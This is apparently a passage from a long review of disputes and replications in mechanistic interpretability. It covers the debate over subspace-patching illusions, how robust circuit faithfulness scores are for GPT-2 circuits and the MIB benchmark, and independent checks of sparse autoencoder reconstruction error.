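Their main technical objection concerns the check that removes the null-space part of a direction. They apply it to the toy network's third hidden number, which Makelov and colleagues treat as obviously correct. Patching a single hidden number is ordinary patching and involves no learned direction. The output reads the hidden numbers with weights (0, 2, 1), so the null space contains every direction at right angles to that vector. The third hidden number's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part, (0,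 −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base input 1 and source input 5, the full patch gives 5. Patching with only the remainder gives 1.8, so 80% of the effect is lost. By this criterion, even the direction everyone regards as correct is an illusion.

This calculation keeps the remainder at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that the original code rescales the remainder to length 1, and that this would make the supposed illusion even larger. In this example, rescaling makes it smaller. A patch along the rescaled remainder, (0, 2, 1)/√5, turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), so the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 and the trusted direction passes.

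But the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes too. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect and the trusted direction keeps only 20%. Either way, the check cannot identify the right direction in this network, and Wu and colleagues' broader criticism still holds despite the mistake. The check is unusually weak here because the toy network outputs a single number, which leaves only one direction outside the null space. GPT-2's MLP has 768 such dimensions, so a direction there does not pass automatically.

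The reply also explains why null-space parts are to be expected. A network's inputs produce only a limited set of activations. In the toy network these are the multiples of (1, 0, 1), a line that is not at right angles to the null space, and nothing in training would make it so. A direction that follows how activations vary will therefore usually have some null-space part. Leaving the normal set of activations doesn't separate the two cases either, because the ordinary patch to (1, 0, 5) also leaves that line. The patch to (3, 2, 1) is arguably stranger, since it gives the second number a value that no input can produce.

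Wu and colleagues' other objections are about the experiments. They judge DAS by interchange accuracy, and had earlier obtained scores of around 85% on a larger model, Alpaca. Anyone following their procedure would therefore have concluded from the MLP direction's 4.2% that the search had found nothing. They also show how the logit score can mislead. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 scores about 50%, although it hardly changes the model's behaviour.

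In the actual experiment, a 46.7% drop in the logit difference takes GPT-2 small's odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. This is a substantial change, even though the top answer usually stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that accuracy is too strict a measure for a single component, because several heads share this signal and three components with effects that size would together flip the answer.

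On factual recall, the reply has the stronger argument. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This can support only the causal model "return the source's answer", and it would be surprising if a flexible search failed to find a direction that does so. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on others. The original paper has no example that combines a high success rate with new test data, because the factual patches succeeded very often but had no separate test set, while the IOI direction was tested on new sentences and rarely flipped the answer.

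Finally, Wu and colleagues object to using activity patterns as causal evidence. Part of the evidence that one direction was dormant was that its values differed little between the two name orders. But a direction's values can track a concept closely without having any effect, so observing them cannot settle what the direction causes. This objection is fair, although the patching results and the random MLP do not depend on the plots of those values. The main text of the reply does not discuss the random MLP.

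### What the rerun settled

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search with the same model and sentence-generating script, and got interchange accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. They also found accuracies of about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% at the output of its attention heads and 69% after the whole layer, which suggests that attention supplied most of the position signal. No single head in the layer scored above roughly zero alone, but leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered accuracy most.

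Because it reused the script, the rerun was closer to a reproduction than to an independent reimplementation. It was still a useful check, and open materials made it easy. Makelov and Lange, who had worked in SERI MATS, an independent research programme, used TransformerLens for the IOI experiments and released their code. Wu and colleagues released a notebook in return. The rerun could not settle whether a 47% drop in logit difference with 4% accuracy is a false alarm from DAS or a clear negative result.

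Geiger is an author of both the reply and the shorter version of the criticised paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR. The fuller 2023 version does not list him as an author but thanks him for help with parts of the writing and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". The reply thanks Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on a draft. The two positions are partly compatible, since someone can think the mechanism is real and worth publishing but object to calling it an illusion.

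The 2023 abstract describes changing a model's behaviour and locating the feature behind it as aims that "diverge". The ICLR abstract instead attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions, which leaves more room for careful use of DAS. The ICLR version also has a much shorter discussion, which omits most of the debate about cancelling signals and about which parts of a model count as meaningful units. Its main text covers only the step from patches to edits, without the attempt to imitate ROME.

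The ICLR version also says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, which is close to what the reply says about factual recall. An appendix in the fuller version gives little support for this. The researchers had expected training on only two names to produce working directions in every layer. They did find overfitting, but the effects in unrelated layers were small, and layer 8 remained the best. The caption of the ICLR results table contains a plainer mistake. It says that higher logit scores mean less successful patches and that 100% means no change, but the paper's text defines the score the other way round. The caption in the fuller version is correct. A reader who trusted the ICLR caption would think that patching the whole MLP, at −8%, had worked best.

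### Checks that researchers can use

Both teams agree that DAS can find a useful position direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and that the layer's MLP contributes little to this task in normal runs. They also agree that the geometry behind the disputed patches is common. Their advice overlaps less, but it fits together into a workable set of checks:

- Search in the residual stream where possible. Everything that earlier layers have written for a token passes through it, so no earlier component can send the signal around the patch. An MLP sits on a side branch that the signal can bypass.
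- Patch the whole component as well. If one direction has a large effect and the whole component has none, the result needs an explanation.
- Remove the null-space part, rescale the remainder to length 1 and repeat the patch. The toy network shows that this is a warning sign and not a definition of a false result.
- Check that earlier components write different values along the direction in ordinary runs, and that later components read from it.
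- Train on many examples, test on new ones, and report accuracy together with the change in logits.
- Repeat the search with random weights in the component. If the effect is just as large, the trained weights do not explain it.

The comparison with a whole-component patch can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a component may matter even if patching or removing all of it seems to do nothing. Other parts of a model sometimes make up for a missing one, which could explain why Bayat Makou and colleagues saw almost no change in 2026 when they ablated the name movers. Researchers need to trace what a component writes and what reads that output before they rule the component out.

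## Circuit faithfulness scores: what rebuilding published experiments found

Researchers who propose a circuit claim that a small set of components and connections accounts for most of a model's performance on a task, which is a larger claim than proposing a single direction. Their main evidence is usually a faithfulness score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rebuilt the experiments behind three published circuits while writing a software library. They found that seemingly minor details of the test could change the scores substantially.

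### How a circuit gets its score

To score a circuit, researchers keep it intact, ablate everything else and compare the output with the full model's. For the IOI task, the usual measure is the share of the logit difference that survives:

share recovered = [F(x)correct − F(x)incorrect] ÷ [M(x)correct − M(x)incorrect] × 100%

M(x) is the full model's logits on prompt x, and F(x) is the logits when only the circuit is intact. If the logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than the logit for "John" in the full model and 3 higher with only the circuit intact, the circuit recovers 75% of the difference.

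The score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A negative score means the circuit favors the wrong name. A score of 150% means it favors the right name by a larger margin than the full model does, which makes it a less faithful copy of the model. On a similar scale, where the full model scores 1, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

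"Ablate everything else" leaves a lot open. Miller and colleagues list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which value to put in place of the original activation
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

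They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

The choice between ablating nodes and edges matters because ablating a node changes a head's output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes it for only one. Suppose the proposed circuit contains head A only because A sends something to head B. A node test leaves A's whole output intact, so A can still influence a third head through a connection that isn't part of the proposed circuit.

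Researchers can replace an activation with zeros, random noise, the activation from one other prompt (resample ablation) or an average over many prompts (mean ablation). The last two remove only what varies between prompts.

### How far the published scores moved

Kevin Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. They took the averages from prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference.

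When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the average rose to nearly 150%, according to their companion post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. Edge ablation leaves fewer connections intact than node ablation, so the extra connections must, on balance, have been pushing the model away from the right answer. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. The result near 150% worried the researchers most, because that test matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues had specified it.

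The second circuit completes parameter names in the documentation of Python functions, in a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who discovered it, found that the circuit alone chose the right name 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. They too had specified edges and token positions but tested whole heads at all positions. The score dropped sharply when the circuit was left intact only at the specified positions, which suggests that relevant computation also happens elsewhere in the prompt. Ablating edges also gave a very different result, and the score was much higher when ablated activations were replaced with averages than with resampled activations.

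The third case looks the most dramatic but weakens the original claim least. Neel Nanda and three colleagues had proposed a circuit that Pythia 2.8B, an open-weight model, uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. They tested it with mean ablation. With resample ablation, its accuracy fell to 0%, which is worse than guessing, because every replacement activation came from an athlete in a different sport and so pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. Nanda's team had only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact. When Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit itself, performance collapsed under both methods, which supports the original claim.

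### Averages, a small dataset and a probable bug

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. Miller and colleagues think it more natural to compute the share for each prompt and then average the shares, and this gave much higher scores. An invented pair of prompts shows how the two can differ:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
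| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

Dividing the averages gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, a perfect 100%, although the circuit is wrong about both prompts. Averaging the shares gives 137.5%.

A peer reviewer of the IOI paper had raised this point. According to the companion post, Wang and colleagues replied that the average difference in logits equals the difference in average logits. That is true, but the reviewer's point was about a ratio, and the average of a ratio generally doesn't equal the ratio of the averages.

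A few prompts can also distort the alternative. If the full model barely prefers one name on some prompt, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and that prompt can dominate the average. Some prompts in the rebuilt experiment scored over 10,000%. The spread of scores is probably more informative than either average. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but often not on a given sentence. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which circuits perform worst, and also found that the IOI and docstring circuits diverge from the full model even on ordinary examples of their own tasks.

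The score also rose with the number of prompts averaged for ablation. Miller and colleagues needed only about four prompts to reproduce the published 87%, and they traced this to a likely bug. The public IOI code divides the requested number of prompts among the sentence templates, so a request for 100 prompts with 15 templates leaves about seven for each. Wang and colleagues had run their experiments on a different codebase, so it is only a plausible guess that the same bug affected the published number. Miller and colleagues suspect that averages over so few prompts still contain traces of particular names and push the model towards them.

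### Why rerunning the code would have missed this

Rerunning the original experiment would presumably have given 87% again. In a later online discussion of replication, one of the three authors wrote that many AI safety papers seem to contain important bugs and poor design choices that mostly go unnoticed. The author added that rerunning released code is usually straightforward, but the rebuilding that exposes such errors takes a lot of time and earns little reward. The author did the rebuilding mainly because the team was creating a library anyway.

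That library, AutoCircuit, works with TransformerLens models and includes zero, mean and resample ablation along with several algorithms for finding circuits. On a two-layer test model, it ran one of those algorithms, ACDC, considerably faster than ACDC's official code. The check was therefore partly a by-product of building open tools, which supports the optimistic view of openness but also suggests that nobody would have paid for the check alone. Miller worked at FAR AI, a research non-profit, and Chughtai and Saunders listed themselves as independent. Arthur Conmy, who had co-written the IOI paper and led the work on ACDC, helped them reproduce his experiments.

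### An answer key that did not match the test

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other search algorithms on Tracr models. These are tiny transformers whose weights come from compiling a short program instead of from training, so researchers know what the network computes. None of the three algorithms fully recovered the "ground truth" circuits.

One of the programs outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that were "x". An edge from the input to an attention head in the second layer supplies only the position of each token. This information is the same in every prompt, so resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and changes nothing, whereas zero ablation removes it. Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in the answer key, as zero ablation requires, but their algorithms searched with resample ablation or an approximation to it, under which the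 edge is unnecessary. Two of the algorithms also ablated nodes, while the answer key listed edges.

After Miller and colleagues corrected both mismatches, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly on both Tracr programs tested. This is the study's clearest correction, because it shows that the earlier failures came from the test. It also affects more papers than the problems with any single circuit, since developers often check new search algorithms against published circuits.

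### What a changing score does and does not show

A circuit can be correct even if its faithfulness score depends on the ablation, because different ablations test the circuit on different tasks. To complete an IOI sentence, GPT-2 has to determine that a name comes next, and then which name. Every IOI prompt needs a name next, so mean ablation, which replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages over such prompts, preserves that information. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to compute it. A circuit that scores well under mean ablation but poorly under zero ablation may still correctly describe how the model chooses between the names.

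In the comments on the post, one reader argued that a sufficiently clear question always has a correct ablation. The reader added that replacing activations with their averages over ordinary web text should remove the expectation of a name about as well as replacing them with zeros, so the term "mean ablation" is incomplete without naming the dataset. One of the post's authors accepted both points.

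The choice between averages and resampled values is harder to settle. Let x be the activations inside the circuit, y the replacement activations outside it, and f(x, y) the resulting output. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), where E is an average over prompts. Resample ablation computes f(x, y) for a single other prompt. The reader thought that both were ways to approximate E[f(x, y)], the average output over all the replacements, with less compute. The two methods would agree on average if f were linear in y, but neural networks are not linear, so they can give different scores even with plenty of data.

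If researchers define a circuit by its edges and token positions, they should ablate everything except those edges at those positions. By this standard, neither the IOI paper nor the docstring paper tested the circuit it proposed. The post concludes that both circuits are "much less faithful than reported" under a more precise method. This seems a little strong for docstring, because the edge-level score rose a lot with mean ablation, and Miller and colleagues hold that there is often no clear reason to prefer one of the two ablation values. For IOI, the study weakens the claim that the listed edges reproduce the model's behaviour. It did not test whether the name movers copy names, a claim supported by separate evidence.

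Better ablations would not fix every problem with the scores either. Niels and Iván examined the IOI paper's formal criteria in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* and found that removing components can make an "incomplete" circuit "complete".

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

To address the wider problem of incomparable tests, Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced a shared benchmark in *MIB* (2025). It specifies the prompts and, for each one, the counterfactual prompt that supplies the replacement activations. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model stores a variable, such as the position of a name.

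Both tracks use four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The variable track adds a fifth dataset, about cities. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A fifth model comes from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits.

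The benchmark's faithfulness formula also takes account of what the model does when everything is ablated:

f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] ÷ [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer, and "nothing" means no component keeps its original activation. If m is 4 for the full model, 1 for the circuit and −2 for the fully ablated model, then f is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. The simpler formula would give 0.25.

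The benchmark scores each method on circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and summarises the resulting faithfulness curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would score better than a perfect copy of the model on CPR but worse on CMD.

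Mueller and colleagues found that the best circuit methods estimated each component's importance from gradients or learned a mask over the components. In the variable track, DAS did best, and SAE latents did no better than individual neurons.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published scores on a private test set that show the same dependence on ablation that Miller and colleagues had found. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge by multiplying the change in an activation by a gradient. Its users can take that change relative to average activations or to the counterfactual prompt. The benchmark always uses the counterfactual prompt for its own test. These were the CMD scores on IOI:

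| Model | EAP with averages | EAP with counterfactuals | Random circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The matched version was closer to the full model in all eleven combinations of language model and task. A fixed convention makes comparisons fairer, but a method's score still depends partly on whether it uses the same ablation as the benchmark.

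The choice of summary measure also matters. The method with the highest CPR on GPT-2's IOI task had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. A single series of circuits could not produce both scores, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 (CPR) implies an average distance from 1 (CMD) of at least 1.43. The method must have selected different edges for the two measures.

The shared task invited anyone to compete on the benchmark, but only three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the variable track. The circuit teams made progress by combining several methods' scores and by discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Arad and colleagues write that all the submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines, but their own results don't fully support this. One submission had a CMD of 0.57 on IOI in Qwen, which is worse than an existing baseline's 0.01.

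### Circuit tests in 2026

In the newest work, *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) criticise both of the benchmark's summary measures, CPR and CMD. CPR rewards circuits that overshoot the full model's performance, and both measures give circuit sizes from 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as sizes from 50% to 51%, where nearly every method does well. They add a measure of how much performance falls when the circuit is patched, and another that subtracts the damage patching does to other tasks. On the benchmark's public test data, their method, JuntaLearner, beat the released circuits of a recent rival, Matryoshka Attribution, on CMD and both new measures. The CMD result is more convincing because the same team designed the other two measures.

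Their method also accounts for backup heads, which take over when GPT-2's name movers fail. Patching the name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.14, against 0.74 for the backups. They then held sets of later components at their normal values to prevent them from compensating. Averaged over many such sets, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Such compensation is consistent with the near-zero effect that Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they ablated the name movers.

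Other researchers have changed how they report their tests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which presents a method for finding backup heads, cites Miller and colleagues as the reason for repeating its test with zeros, averages, resampled values and Gaussian noise. Its score stayed between 0.941 and 0.974, where 1 is perfect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with averages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100.

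Researchers have not settled on a common convention, though. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation for all its circuit evaluations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, defends mean ablation on the grounds that it gives more complete circuits than activation patching, but acknowledges that even part of a stricter test was much harder to pass in early results. The choice of ablation can determine whether a circuit appears to work at all. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits with activations from corrupted prompts. With average activations instead, its docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

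*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) also overstates the correction. The paper presents a library that reports several checks instead of one faithfulness score, and it cites Miller and colleagues as having shown that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. In the Tracr experiment, all three methods reached a perfect score once the test matched the answer key, so they tied rather than reversing order.

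Shared scores also leave part of the original claim untested. The IOI paper proposed both which heads matter and what each one does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing datasets, including Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, evaluate only where a circuit is. A method can therefore rank first on the leaderboard even if no one has checked an explanation of how its circuits work.

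## Independent checks of reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) almost never reproduces an activation exactly. Researchers therefore test one much as they test a circuit, by putting the simplified version into the model and measuring how much of the original behaviour remains. Even a small error can change the behaviour a lot, because the SAE's training loss treats every direction alike, while the rest of the network may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. For example, if the activation is (10, 1) and later layers read only the second number, the reconstructions (9, 1) and (10, 0) are both at distance 1 from it, and each misses about 1% of its squared length. Only the second reconstruction affects the later layers, because it replaces the number they read with zero.

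Most of the SAEs discussed here reconstruct the residual stream. The reconstruction replaces everything the earlier layers have written, so all the later layers work from the altered version.

### The exchange over Joseph Bloom's SAEs

Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released one SAE for the residual stream entering each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. For each SAE he reported the model's cross-entropy loss after he had swapped in the reconstructions. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unaltered model's loss of 3.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.7%. These are some of his results:

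| Layer | Variance explained | Active latents per token | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.15% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 54 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59 | 3.57 |
| No SAE | | | 3.3 |

A more accurate SAE did not always harm the model less. The layer 4 SAE was less accurate than the layer 3 SAE but harmed the model less, and the layer 11 SAE was more accurate than the layer 10 SAE but harmed it more.

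Bloom described his reconstruction scores as "pretty good". A commenter replied that an increase of 0.3 seemed "quite substantial", because it was roughly the difference between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The commenter also asked what would happen with SAEs in every layer at once, since the errors might add up. Another reader thought the comparison was probably about right but pointed out that it mixed different datasets and tokenizers, and that no smaller GPT-2 existed to compare with. Bloom had never inserted more than one SAE at a time, though he had seen errors from early layers spread to later ones. He proposed changing the description to "pretty good as compared to our previous results", but the main text of the post still has the original wording.

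The participants then debated whether the loss mattered. One argued that researchers can explain a narrow task, monitor a model or steer it without matching its performance on all text. The original commenter answered that any method can look perfect on a narrow enough set of inputs. For example, a layer produces one vector on a single token, and a researcher could declare that vector to be the active "feature", but this explanation would be useless on the next prompt. The other participant replied that the explanation of the IOI task generalises fairly well to new prompts, and doubted that large models rely on a few general algorithms. They did not settle this disagreement, which is probably the main reason people interpret the same loss figures so differently.

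### How "loss recovered" can hide the damage

Bloom at least published the raw losses. Many papers convert them into a percentage:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) ÷ (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, so the reconstruction is being compared with a broken model. If that model assigned equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, its loss would be ln 50,257, or about 10.8. The loss can be even higher if the model assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

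The first row below uses the worst loss in Bloom's table. The other losses and both values of L_zero are made up for illustration.

| Loss with SAE | Loss recovered if L_zero is 10.8 | Loss recovered if L_zero is 13 | Fall in typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.57 | 96.4% | 97.2% | 24% |
| 4.05 | 90.0% | 92.3% | 53% |
| 4.80 | 80.0% | 84.5% | 78% |

An SAE can recover 90% of the loss and still more than halve the probability the model typically gives to the right token. The same SAE also scores higher when the ablated model used as the baseline performs worse.

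In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) call zero ablation a "generous" baseline. They write that good SAEs generally recover 80% to 99% of the loss, but that at 80% the model performs like a much smaller one.

Scores from different parts of a network are not comparable either. *Attention SAEs scale to GPT-2 Small*, which announced another open set of SAEs, reports that they often recover more than 80% of the loss. This is not necessarily worse than 96%, because zeroing one attention layer's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. If zeroing it raised the loss by only 0.1, an SAE that recovered 80% would raise the loss by 0.02.

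### A replication that failed at first

Readers of Bloom's post also checked his code and numbers. Within a day, someone had found an error in training code meant to revive dead latents, which never fire. Bloom confirmed the bug but concluded that the SAEs were still quite good. They had few dead latents, partly because he had made the dictionaries smaller.

Sam Marks, who had his own SAEs and evaluation code, then tried to replicate the results for layers 1 and 7. He got a much higher loss than Bloom and thought a bug was equally likely to be in his code or Bloom's. He also noticed that Bloom had made a small mistake in calculating the variance explained by not subtracting the mean first. Bloom agreed, but correcting this barely changed his figures. They tried different datasets and loaded each other's SAEs. Bloom briefly thought the discrepancy came from a difference in how their code handled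 an offset, but this was wrong.

Logan Riggs found that the real cause was passage length. Bloom had trained and tested his SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had tested them on passages of any length. When Marks limited his test to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's results. The published losses were correct, but only at that length, a limit that a user could easily miss. Rerunning Bloom's code would not have revealed this limit.

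Anders and Bloom followed this up by testing passages of 1,024 tokens. The reconstruction error and the damage to the model's performance rose sharply after token 128, most of all in early layers. They recommended training on longer passages, though they could not rule out that long passages are simply harder. They also used 1,000 questions from Lambada, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 small without an SAE got 26.6% right. Adding an SAE lowered accuracy only slightly in early layers but appreciably in late ones.

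Anders and Bloom also looked at how errors spread. When they replaced an early activation with its reconstruction, the later layers' SAEs usually became less accurate on the resulting activations. The layer 9 SAE did worse whichever earlier layer they replaced. They did not claim to understand why. Their post needed a correction after a reader found a bug in one of its figures.

### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

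A rise in loss does not show whether an SAE's errors are unusually harmful, because any change of the same size might do as much damage. Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this on Bloom's SAEs with a modified copy of Bloom's library, and published his code. Let x be an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and ε the distance between them. The experiment went as follows:

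1. Run the model normally and record its probabilities for the next token.
2. Replace x with x̂ and record the new probabilities.
3. Replace x instead with x + εu, where u is a random direction of length 1.
4. Compare how far each replacement moved the probabilities.

He measured the movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up p ln(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the original probability and q the new one. It is zero only if no probability changes. Loss can miss such changes. If the model still gives the right token a probability of 10% but the probabilities of all other tokens change, the loss stays the same and the loss recovered is 100%.

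Across 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random points at the same distance from the original activations, depending on the layer. They also raised the loss two to four times as much. Gurnee called these errors "pathological" and suggested that reducing reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model.

He ruled out several simple explanations. SAEs with this kind of sparsity penalty tend to produce vectors that are too short, but when he shortened the original activation to the reconstruction's length without changing its direction, the predictions hardly changed. Stretching the reconstruction to the original's length made the result slightly worse. Errors might also build up over a passage because an SAE makes similar mistakes on every token, while random errors are independent. To test this, he replaced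 the activation of only the 32nd token in each of 16,000 passages. The gap at that token was still more than twofold in every layer.

The results were less uniform for individual tokens. Gurnee took the layer 6 activation of one token in each of several passages and compared each reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. The size of the gap was unrelated to how common the token was.

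When he repeated the basic test on SAEs for GPT-2's attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, so in at least one layer the reconstruction did slightly less damage than random noise. He had expected a smaller gap, because these SAEs replace one layer's contribution and leave the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

### Doubts and a partial replication in the comments

The first possible explanation Gurnee listed was a poor baseline. He imagined a space of 1,000 dimensions, 500 of which have little effect on the model's output. A random error spreads over all 1,000, so only about half of its squared length falls in the 500 that matter. Because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, an error of the same size confined to those 500 would have about twice the effect. For this alone to produce a 4.5-fold gap, about 78% of the dimensions would need to have little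 effect on the output.

One commenter argued that the result might be evidence in favour of SAEs. A random vector is nearly at right angles to every direction that later layers read, so the network could filter it out as noise. An error along real feature directions would change a few of those readings a lot. Gurnee found this plausible but replied that, if so, the reconstructions should always do far more damage than the random points, and many didn't. Other readers suspected that the SAEs were missing some features, or that noise of equal length was not a fair comparison.

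Gurnee had asked others to replicate the test on their own models. One commenter reported results for the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, matching the random vectors by angle instead of distance. For GPT-2's first attention layer, random changes had a very large effect, unlike in Gurnee's attention test. The commenter thought both results were probably correct, because his SAE was less accurate there and large random changes do much more damage than small ones. He had not yet tested the main finding, which concerned the residual stream.

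### A fairer random baseline

Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim returned to the baseline seven months later in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had already tried to improve on plain random directions by generating artificial activations with the same average and correlations as real ones, then moving each real activation towards an artificial one. But the direction from an activation x to a target is target − x, so the change partly removes the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions with this −x component moved the model's output more than directions without it, and called Heimersheim and Mendel's baseline flawed. Lee (2024) says in a forum post that he ran the experiments and wrote them up, with advice from Heimersheim.

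Their solution was to take two other activations and use the difference between them:

d = x₁ − x₂

They tried this with pairs of artificial activations and with pairs of real ones. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, subtracting one activation from the other cancels any fixed offset and leaves a mixture of feature directions. A change along this difference, d, is still random, but it stays roughly within the part of the space that the model uses.

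Lee and Heimersheim first repeated Gurnee's test and confirmed that reconstructions changed the predictions much more than plain random vectors did. The gap mostly closed when they used the new baselines. At layer 6, the reconstructions and the artificial mixtures had nearly the same effect across SAEs of different sparsity. Results at other layers varied considerably, which they did not explain. In their abstract, they describe the errors as "no longer pathologically high", which is fair for layer 6 but a little strong for the whole model. Later descriptions went further. For example, Joshua Engels and colleagues wrote in a 2024 study that the effect "disappears".

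Gurnee's measurements still hold after this correction, but his word "pathological" is harder to justify. An SAE's error seems to be about as harmful as a realistic change of the same size, at least in the middle of GPT-2 small. This doesn't reduce the damage itself, since Bloom's SAE for layer 11 still raises the loss from 3.3 to 3.57 regardless of the random vector used for comparison.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested the directions of single latents. All of them affected the output more than plain random directions, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that SAEs find important directions. Compared with the new baseline, some SAEs' latents had more effect and others less, depending on the SAE's type and sparsity. The better baseline therefore weakened a piece of evidence for SAEs as well as one against them. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*,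 Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that artificial activations built from SAE latents behave differently from real ones. Small changes to a real activation hardly affect the output until they pass a certain size. The artificial activations lacked this stable region, even when their latents followed realistic statistics.

### How much of the error is predictable

A realistic size of effect doesn't make the errors random. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well they could predict an SAE's error from the activation it was given. They worked on newer open models, Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, with 329 SAEs that other teams had released. For each SAE they looked for the matrix B that gave the best fit to

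x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. B explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, which the abstract summarises as "about half". The length of the error was easier to predict. A linear function of x explained 70% to 95% of its variance in most cases, although the fit was poor in the first and last few layers.

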